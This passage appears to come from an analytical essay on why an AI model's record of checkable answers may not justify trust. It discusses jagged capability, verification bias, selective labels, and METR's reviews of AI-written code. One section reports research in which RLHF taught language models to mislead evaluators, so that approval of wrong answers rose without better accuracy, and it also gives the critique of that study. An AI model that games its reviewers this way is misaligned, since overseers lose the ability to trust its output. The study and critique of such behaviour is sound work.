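In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) gives a mathematical account of why performance can stay uneven as models improve. He treats each task as a point on a line and its right answer as a number. Nearby tasks have similar answers, but the answers vary irregularly along the line, following Brownian motion, so the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between their tasks. The AI knows the right answers at some scattered points. It estimates the answer anywhere else by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side.

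In a gap of length X between two known points, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is

d(X − d)/X.

The expected squared error is zero at both ends of a gap of length X, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average. In the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2, compared with 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2. The user doesn't know where the known points are, so she can't tell a task next to one of them from a task in the middle of a long gap.

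Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But in every 10 metres, someone crossing the bridge walks 2 metres on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average length of the span beneath her is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If she would accept an average of up to 6 metres and knew only the 5-metre average, she would wrongly think the bridge was safe enough.

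Gans models scaling (using more data and computing power) as adding pylons. Doubling their density halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres, so the average span falls to 2.5 metres and the average the walker experiences falls to 3.4. She still spends 80% of her time on the long spans. The experienced average is the ordinary average times 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. Halving every span halves both the standard deviation and the mean, so c stays the same. For this bridge c is 0.6, so the experienced average is 1.36 times the ordinary one both before and after. If the pylons stand at random points, c is 1 and the experienced average is double the ordinary one.

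Scaling still helps. The walker with a limit of 6 metres can now cross. With randomly placed pylons and an average span of 5 metres, spans longer than 8 metres make up about 52% of the bridge. Doubling the density of pylons cuts this to 17%, though the spans remain just as uneven relative to their average length.

Even that depends on developers adding new pylons without regard to where the long spans are. But developers often look for tasks on which a model fails and train it on more examples of them. The table compares two ways of adding the same number of pylons.

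| Pylons | Spans in each 10 metres | Average span | Experienced average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| Doubled, every span halved | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.36 |
| Doubled, all new ones in the long spans | 2, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 2.5 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

The difference between 5 and 6.8 also depends on how someone tests the bridge. An engineer who counts each span once gets 5, but one who inspects random spots gets 6.8, the same as the walker. A benchmark that samples tasks as users meet them would therefore give the right average. A benchmark misleads in this way only if it draws too many questions from near the known points, which is quite likely when it uses familiar exam questions. Users may also prefer familiar questions, and would then meet the long gaps less often than Gans assumes.

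The single line and the Brownian motion matter less. They give the exact formulas, but Gans argues that users would also be overexposed to large gaps in a space of many dimensions. His model is theoretical, and its known points idealise what training does. The bus problem suggests that real gaps can depend on features that would never appear on a user's map of the tasks, such as whether a number is prime.

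### Exams designed for people

An exam tests a sample of what a candidate should know, and examiners choose the sample with people's typical mistakes in mind. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such an exam is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways as people.

Suppose a teacher wants to test whether her pupils understand how to work out the number of buses needed for a school trip. Pupils usually go wrong by forgetting to round up, so she sets only problems in which the division leaves a remainder. She can reasonably conclude that the pupils who pass have understood. But a model that always adds one bus to the whole-number part of the answer would also pass, because that is correct whenever there is a remainder. Its mistake would show only when the division is exact, and she left those problems out because no pupil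 gets them wrong.

The pupils and the model got identical results, but the results support different conclusions because the teacher knows which misunderstandings pupils have. The paper uses the term "keystone questions" for questions that are enough to establish understanding in people, and a model that answers them correctly without understanding the concept produces a "potemkin". The paper reports high rates of potemkins, both in tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases and with an automated method, even in models that do well on ordinary benchmarks.

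Uneven capability weakens a common argument based on professional exams. A model that passes a medical exam has shown that it can answer those questions. To infer that it has the other abilities of a doctor who passes, we would need to know that these abilities go together in models as they do in people. Human experts' abilities are also uneven, because they specialise.

### Replies from general ability and task demands

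Even when a model's capability is jagged, its performance on one task is some evidence of its performance on another. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were both among the top three of 19 models on the easy questions in all three subjects, and the smallest Baichuan2 model came last in all three. Models that solved more of the hard coding problems also tended to be more consistent on the easy ones (a rank correlation of 0.80). Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more reliable on simple tasks. These results fit Miller and colleagues' finding that the more accurate of two models usually stays ahead on new data.

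The set of tasks that AI can do also changes over time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe people's remaining advantages over AI as shrinking "benchmark by benchmark". On GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but require several steps, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in 2023. Later systems have closed much of that gap. This is a reason to distrust old lists of things that models can't do. It helps a user less with a particular task today, because a model's average score can rise while she still doesn't know which tasks it can't do.

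Users can also learn from experience. The people surveyed by Vafa and colleagues had seen one answer from an unnamed model, and the researchers expect such judgements to change as people gain experience. In Gans's model, a user who can see a bridge's pylons benefits from it even if nobody should cross it blindly, because she uses the short spans and avoids the long ones. But finding the pylons by trial and error is slow when tasks can differ in many ways.

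A more systematic approach is to compare tasks by what they require, not by subject or wording. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. They built a profile of a model's abilities from its results at each level of each demand. They then predicted whether the model would answer a given question correctly by comparing the question's demands with the model's past results. The predictions also worked on tasks and benchmarks that weren't used to fit the method, and there they were more accurate than predictions based only on the text of the questions.

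The pharmacist could use the same idea on a small scale by rating each question from 0 to 5 for calculation and for specialist knowledge. If her 300 adult questions never scored above 2 on either scale and the question about the premature baby scores 4 on both, the record doesn't cover it, even though all 301 questions are about doses. If she has also checked the model's answers to many questions about kidney failure and cancer drugs that score 4 on both scales, those answers may be better evidence than the ones about adult doses. This method improves on judging by subject, but it works only for demands that somebody has thought to rate. A scale for calculation difficulty would give the same rating to two bus problems that differ only in whether the answer is prime.

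## Human experts and how far competence carries across domains

Suppose the pharmacist also asks a colleague about the premature baby. He has answered her questions about adult doses correctly for years, but his record includes no more cases involving babies than the model's does. She would probably still trust him further than the model, and she may be right to, because she knows more about him than just his past answers.

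Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five exist in some form for models, but some are weaker evidence than they are for human experts.

Take agreement. If an expert X believes a claim H, that multiplies the odds on H by the probability that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds are multiplied again by

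P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If both experts are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each one's belief in H multiplies the odds of H by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Starting from even odds, one expert raises the probability of H to 90%, and two raise it to 98.8%. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, the second factor is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. Agreement from a second copy of the same model similarly adds little, and agreement from a different model trained on much the same text may add less than an independent expert's would.

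An expert's financial interests also affect how far their conclusions can be trusted. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of non-profit-sponsored research reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Developers publish many of the test scores for their own models, so buyers have a similar reason to be careful.

### Chess players and doctors with unfamiliar cases

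Expert chess players specialise in certain openings, the standard sequences of moves that begin a game. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, asked players of similar general skill to remember positions and solve problems, some from openings they specialised in and some from other openings. Within their specialism, they did about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. If skill follows a bell curve, that is the gap between an average player and one better than 84% of the group. The players also approached the problems differently inside and outside their specialism.

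This is probably partly because much of a chess player's skill is recognition. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated in 1973 that masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. They also found that experts remember far less of a board when the pieces are in meaningless positions. A master still has plenty of general skill in an unfamiliar opening, but someone who had watched him play only his favourite opening would overestimate how well he plays others.

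Doctors vary from case to case as well. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka studied how doctors reach a diagnosis in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), and found that a doctor's performance on one case was a poor guide to the same doctor's performance on another. Medical educators call this case specificity, and it affects how many cases an exam needs. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of r, the average over k cases has a correlation with the average over another k cases of

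kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an invented r of 0.2, it takes 16 cases to raise this to 0.8.

A low correlation between cases means that a few cases can't separate the better doctors from the worse ones, but the doctors may still be reliable. If every doctor gets 90% of cases right and the mistakes fall at random, the correlation is zero, yet any of these doctors will probably be right about the next patient. A patient who trusts a new doctor is therefore relying mostly on the standard of the profession, and there is no comparable standard for a new model.

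### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus that expertise appears only under conditions like these.

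Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular babies, they identified various cues, including some not yet in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so even a very experienced nurse who had learned only from adults could have misread them.

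Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrates a different problem, misleading feedback, with an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

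One person can meet the conditions for some tasks and not for others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. They warn that both professionals and onlookers have trouble telling where the expertise ends, because feeling confident is an unreliable guide.

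The two conditions are also a sensible test for learned systems. Training gives a model rapid feedback on more examples than a person could study in a lifetime. Even simple statistical formulas do well in noisy environments, because they apply weak cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas beat human judgement in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that an algorithm needs both a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Feedback can also mislead a model, as it misled the typhoid doctor. The program that learned the tray rule got clear, immediate feedback on every photograph, but that feedback rewarded it for relying on the tray.

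### A physicist judges an epidemic model

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers who tested these claims didn't find the effects. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) is about experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. For Ballantyne, competence requires enough evidence to answer the field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can easily trespass by accident, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields.

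Suppose a physicist comments on an epidemic forecast. He has worked with equations for growth and decay all his life, and the epidemic model consists of such equations. Reported cases have risen from 100 to 800 a day in nine days. He calculates that they are doubling every three days and, at this rate, will grow by a factor of about 1,000 in thirty more days. His arithmetic is correct. But an epidemiologist knows that laboratories have greatly expanded their testing. If they now detect four times as large a share of infections as they did nine days ago, infections have only doubled in that time and, at that rate, will grow by a factor of about ten in the next thirty days.

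Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, which is false here. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. That could support a narrow criticism of the model, but not the forecast. For example, if the model's equations make people vanish without dying or leaving, the physicist can prove the model faulty, whatever epidemiologists know about testing.

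Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the expert's skills transfer. He reviews experiments in which skills transferred and others in which they didn't. In one, first performed in 1908, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. In another, historians who didn't specialise in American history interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington worse than specialists did, but better than school pupils. Yet Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. People also apply familiar methods to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

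Transfer is more likely when the expert knows that the old and new problems share an underlying structure. The physicist knows this about the growth equations but not about how case reports relate to infections. Ballantyne argues that a good record in one field doesn't make up for missing knowledge of this kind, since small changes of context can stop a skill from carrying over. The likeness premise therefore applies to people too, so if a classical pianist claims to play jazz, we should ask to hear some before believing the claim.

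The physicist can still be useful. He can say what will happen *if* infections keep doubling every three days, and Ballantyne treats conditional claims like this as part of an expert's own field. He can also ask an epidemiologist to check his conclusion. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers can justify their trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also know whom to defer to and how. A physicist who asked about testing before he published would have met much of that requirement.

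### Predictions that a novice can check later

The pharmacist can look up adult doses, but a novice often can't tell whether an expert's answers are right. Goldman explains how the novice may still be able to use the expert's track record. He calls a statement esoteric for people who can't judge it and exoteric for people who can, and the same statement can change from one to the other. For example, the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe can check it by looking at the sky. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge, without understanding what it is.

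Correctly predicting eclipses is strong evidence that someone knows astronomy, because a guess would almost certainly fail. Someone who announced every morning that there would be no eclipse that day could build a longer, nearly perfect record without knowing any astronomy.

Some expert claims never become exoteric, so a novice can never check them directly. To trust them because of the expert's track record, the novice has to assume that the expert reaches them by the same method as the claims that were checked, and that the method works equally well for both. This is reasonable for the date of an ancient eclipse that nobody recorded, since an astronomer calculates it in much the same way as the date of a future one, but it is not always so safe. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years, and Babylonian scholars also read eclipses as omens about the king.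 A citizen who saw the eclipses arrive on time had good evidence for the cycle but none for the omens, although both came with the same authority. Someone who has checked a model's forecasts against what happened needs the same two assumptions to trust its claims about things that nobody will ever observe.

### Duede's reasons for not treating models as experts

We can often ask a human expert how she reached a conclusion. Duede thinks this is the main reason models don't fit the category of expert. He imagines a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that her peers have reviewed her work. Duede calls the proof a first-order reason for believing the theorem, and the reputation and review higher-order reasons. The higher-order reasons are good only because there is a sound proof,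 which people with the right training can examine.

Duede is willing to suppose that a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs. But because the model is opaque, nobody can evaluate those reasons, so trust in the model can't rest on anyone having checked them. He doesn't think current techniques for explaining models solve this, because they estimate how the output would change if the input were a little different, and researchers then have to infer what the model was responding to. With a mathematician, we can check the proof itself instead of estimating what she would have said about a slightly different theorem.

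The neonatal nurses complicate this argument. They couldn't state their reasons at first, but a doctor would have been foolish to ignore them. Duede is writing about scientific claims, where giving reasons is part of the job, so he could treat the nurses as a different case. But even without their reasons, the hospital had good grounds for relying on them, because it knew they had cared for many sick babies and later seen which ones were infected. It would usually know much less about a language model, because the supplier is unlikely to say how many premature babies appear in the training text or how often the text gives the right dose.

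Unlike most of the systems Duede had in mind, language models can also write out an argument. If a model produces a proof, a mathematician can check it line by line and base her belief on the proof instead of the model's record. An argument for a drug dose is harder to check this way, and a wrong answer can come with reasoning that looks sound, as Akimitsu's economics problems show.

### Qualifications and the habit of declining

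The pharmacist's colleague has a degree and a licence. His exam marks are better evidence of his other abilities than the same marks would be for a model, because models can produce potemkins, where they answer test questions about a concept correctly without understanding it as a person would. His profession also trained him under supervision and can discipline him for a careless answer.

He has probably also learned to say when a question is beyond him. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgements outside their competence. Declining such requests can make the answers people do give much more accurate. Suppose the colleague would get 60 of 100 neonatal questions right if he had to answer them all, but he declines 30 of the 40 he would get wrong. He then gets 60 of 70 right, or 86%. A model with the same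 knowledge that always answers is right 60% of the time. Developers can train models to decline, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the more advanced models they tested did so less often than earlier ones.

Kahneman and Klein, however, think that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts tend to be overconfident in their long-term judgements, because feedback on them is slow and ambiguous. Ballantyne adds that people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge they would need to notice how little they know. A colleague's willingness to answer is therefore better evidence of competence in a pharmacy, where mistakes tend to be discovered, than in a television studio.

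### Testing a model more widely than any person

Developers can test a model on far more cases than an examiner can test a person. A developer could ask a model 300 questions about each of 100 subjects. At two minutes a question, a person would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to answer them all, and would get tired and learn things along the way. The developer can give every question to the same model in the same state, and can therefore directly test many abilities that examiners of people have to take for granted.

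Language models are also trained on a wider range of fields than any person. Ballantyne doubts trespassers partly because they lack background knowledge of the other field. This objection is weaker against a language model, which has trained on epidemiology as well as physics and might well have generated a question about the testing. His other reason, that trespassers have no record in the new field, still applies.

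Success in many fields is itself a record from which one could predict success in another. If the model did well in 98 of the 100 subjects, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 99/102, or 97%, that it will do well in the next. This is a much better argument than one from adult doses alone, and it explains why people reasonably expect more from a general-purpose model than from a program that has only read X-rays. But it assumes that the next subject comes from the same population as those tested, and the developer could test the model only on subjects in which somebody already had the right answers.

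## Verification bias in records built from checkable outputs

The pharmacist had the same constraint as the developer, because she could check the model only on doses listed in her formulary. Verification bias is error in an accuracy estimate that arises when people check only some outputs and don't choose them at random. This bias, which medical researchers have studied for more than forty years, undermines the sample premise.

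### A cancer scan with missing biopsies

To measure a cancer scan's accuracy, researchers need to know which patients have cancer, and that usually takes a biopsy. But doctors seldom biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so researchers mostly find out whether cancer is present in patients whose scans look abnormal. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem in 1983 and proposed a correction.

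Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and 40 of the 400 with normal ones.

| Scan | Biopsied, cancer | Biopsied, no cancer | All patients, cancer (estimate) | All patients, no cancer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 67 | 33 |
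| Normal | 5 | 35 | 50 | 350 |

A scan's sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whose scan is abnormal, and its specificity is the share of patients without cancer whose scan is normal. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients with each scan result are typical of all patients with that result. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably do. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, so about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably do. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. On the corrected figures, the scan misses 43% of cancers, compared with 9% among the biopsied patients.

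Verification bias can also make a test look worse than it is. The scan was right about 85 of the 115 biopsied patients (74%), but the corrected estimate for all 500 is 83%. The first figure is lower because most biopsies were on patients with abnormal scans, and abnormal results were right less often than normal ones. In the same way, a pharmacist who looks up only the answers that seem odd will probably underestimate her model's accuracy. She will probably overestimate it if she looks up only the easy ones.

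The correction works only if, within each row, the choice to do a biopsy has nothing to do with whether the patient has cancer. Statisticians call this condition missing at random. If doctors also took account of recorded facts such as age, an analyst can divide the rows by age and correct each part. But suppose doctors biopsied those 40 patients with normal scans because the patients looked ill, and nobody wrote that down. Fewer than one in eight of the other 360 would then have cancer. If none of them did, the true sensitivity would be 93%, and the table would look the same.

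Even when the condition holds, the result can depend on very few patients. If doctors had found two cancers among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that women could take themselves. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no cancers that the test had missed, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed cancer would have cut that to 70%.

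Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to compare algorithms with judges. A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and only a released defendant can fail to come back for trial. If a program recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can find out whether the program was right. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). As D’Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

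The medical correction can mislead here, where it would use released defendants to estimate what jailed defendants with similar files would have done. Judges see things that aren't in the file, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If they release the people who seem most reliable, the estimate will make jailed defendants look safer than they are. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations.

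The correction also needs every kind of case to have some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable with selective labels, because some cases look so clear to the people deciding that they never make the decision that would reveal the outcome. For example, if judges always jail defendants with a certain kind of file, there are no released defendants with similar files to compare them with.

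Selection can even reverse what a model learns. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart condition that leaves no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors send everyone with an alarming ECG for a definitive test. When the ECG looks normal, they test 90% of the patients with the hidden condition, because of their chest pain, and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, they test 90 with the condition and 90 without it. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have the condition, compared with 10% of those with alarming ECGs. A model trained only on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a sign of the condition, even though only 10 of the 820 untested patients have it.

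Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three ECG models to predict which patients would soon need a stent or bypass operation, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among tested patients, the models had an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting death, heart attack and similar events within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Nobody knows what the invasive test would have found in the untested patients, so the two sets of figures measure different outcomes and the size of the drop is uncertain. But models trained on types of heart attack that show up on an ECG had an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients, which suggests that the change of outcome doesn't fully explain the drop.

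### 600 checked answers out of 1,000

Suppose a hospital's language model gives 1,000 answers in a year. Staff can check 600 of them against reference books, and 588 are right, so the model's record is 98%. The other 400 concern unusual combinations of drugs and illnesses that the books don't cover. If a is the share of those 400 that are right, the model's overall accuracy is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × a = 58.8% + 0.4a.

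Without further assumptions, a could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall accuracy lies between 58.8% and 98.8%. The width of this range equals the share of cases left out, as with the X-rays from infants. Neither a longer record of the same kind nor the medical correction would narrow it.

If the hospital counted every answer that nobody complained about as right, it would get 98.8%, the top of the range. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a medical version of this practice, in which researchers record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, a model trained on such records will underestimate the disease in women and may recommend fewer tests for them, which would widen the gap in the records.

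A more careful approach is to state an assumption and calculate what follows from it. If the unchecked answers are at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the checked ones, their accuracy, a, is at least 78% and overall accuracy is at least 90%. If the difference could be 50 points, overall accuracy could be as low as 78%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies a similar approach to algorithms in general. It gives ranges when decision makers may have used unrecorded information, and single estimates only under assumptions much like those of the medical correction.

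A doctor with a question that the books don't answer needs to know how accurate the model is on questions whose answers can't be checked, rather than how accurate it is overall. A record built from checkable outputs puts no limit on how high or low that accuracy could be. Her situation is common, because people have most use for a model's answer when they can't easily look it up.

### Reviewers who miss errors

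All of this assumes that the verdicts are correct, which is the record premise. Suppose instead that reviewers miss some errors but never reject a correct answer, and they check 100 answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones.

| Per 100 answers | Easy work | Hard work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy on record | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 50% |

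The recorded error rate is e × d, where e is the true error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. It is 5% on both the easy work (10% × 50%) and the hard work (50% × 10%), because difficulty made the model wrong five times as often and the reviewers one fifth as likely to notice each error. If the reviewers had caught only two of the 50 errors in 100 hard answers, the model would have looked better at the hard work than at the easy work. An answer that has passed review is right about 95% of the time on the easy work (90 of 95) and about 53% of the time on the hard work (50 of 95).

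Checks can also reject right answers, which makes a record look worse than it should. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI explains that the automatic tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. Faulty answer keys cause both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, and includes problems with collecting and labelling test data among its nine reasons for caution.

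### Automatic tests and full reviews of code

Programming is a good place to look for these errors, because a computer can test a program in seconds while a full review takes an expert's time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automated tests with full reviews.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent, a system that let the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet edit files and run commands, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and judged that none was ready for the project to use. Of the four that had passed the tests, one didn't properly do what the task required, all came with inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to fix,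 on tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average.

None out of four is weak evidence about how often code that passes tests is usable, since it is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. The projects also had unusually high standards. METR could include only tasks that had tests, and it acknowledges that such tasks may be more clearly defined than most.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they weren't told who or what had written each change.

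The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of their refusals reflected personal judgement or the artificial setting. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some maintainers may have recognised the human-written changes, which would make the adjusted gap too large.

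The maintainers' reasons relate to different premises. Sometimes the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, so the tests had passed incorrect code and the record premise failed. In other cases the code worked but was badly written. The test results were then correct for what they measured, and the mistake would be to assume that code that passed the tests was ready to use.

METR's own study resembled the cancer scans in that maintainers reviewed every AI change that passed the tests but only 31 that failed. METR counted the other failures as unacceptable. The 31 changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected good code on one of those problems. An estimate based on one case is fragile, as Cronin and Vickers showed, but by a rough calculation, even five times that rate of wrongful rejections would close only about half of the 24-point gap.

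METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after comments, and the newest model dates from September 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different test because the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material has got into models' training data.

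### Approval without correctness

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training teaches the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of convincing wrong answers, this training can reward the model for producing them.

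Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. For the passages, one reward was based on judgements of this task and another on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the models were rewarded for passing two simple tests, which roughly imitated how the evaluators checked code.

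| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the earlier formula, e stayed about the same while d fell. If a model wrote 50 wrong programs in every 100 both before and after training, and evaluators accepted all the correct ones, these approval rates would raise its recorded accuracy from 65% to 74%.

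Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge having only partial evidence that the corrections remove the effect, but argue that the bugs are enough to put the conclusions in doubt. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial models, although the mechanism is plausible.

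### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

One reply is that checkable and uncheckable tasks call on many of the same skills, so if 588 of the 600 checked answers were right, it would be strange to treat the model's other 400 as random guesses. The earlier evidence that better models tend to be better on many tasks supports this. If so, the record is biased but still informative, and the question is how large the bias is.

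The gap between models' performance on checkable work and on other work could grow. Developers now train many models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as coding problems with automatic tests, and METR pointed out in a 2025 report that this might improve models more on checkable work. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on such tasks, and have experts grade both on work that no program can grade. METR's studies provide only indirect evidence because they compare finished products that differ in many other ways.

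The results are mixed. In the 2025 study, code that passed the tests had poor documentation in 75% of cases, and code that failed had it in 89%. Formatting problems occurred in 75% and 73% of cases. Passing the tests therefore gave little indication of the quality of the rest of the work, but only 4 submissions passed and 11 failed. In the 2026 study, models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores on the automatic tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR calls this weak evidence.

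Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, against 51 for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many that now passed were badly written. The next Claude model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, passed on only 63, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed on 61 and wrote markedly worse code than the Claude models, by the maintainers' standards. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 about equal.

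METR suggests that language models might learn to grade the less checkable qualities well enough for developers to train on those too. That could shrink the gap, but a grading model has its own value of d, and errors it regularly misses won't appear in the record.

To measure the bias in its record, the hospital would have to pay specialists to answer some of the 400 unchecked questions, preferably a random sample. This method does not work for outputs that no person can check.

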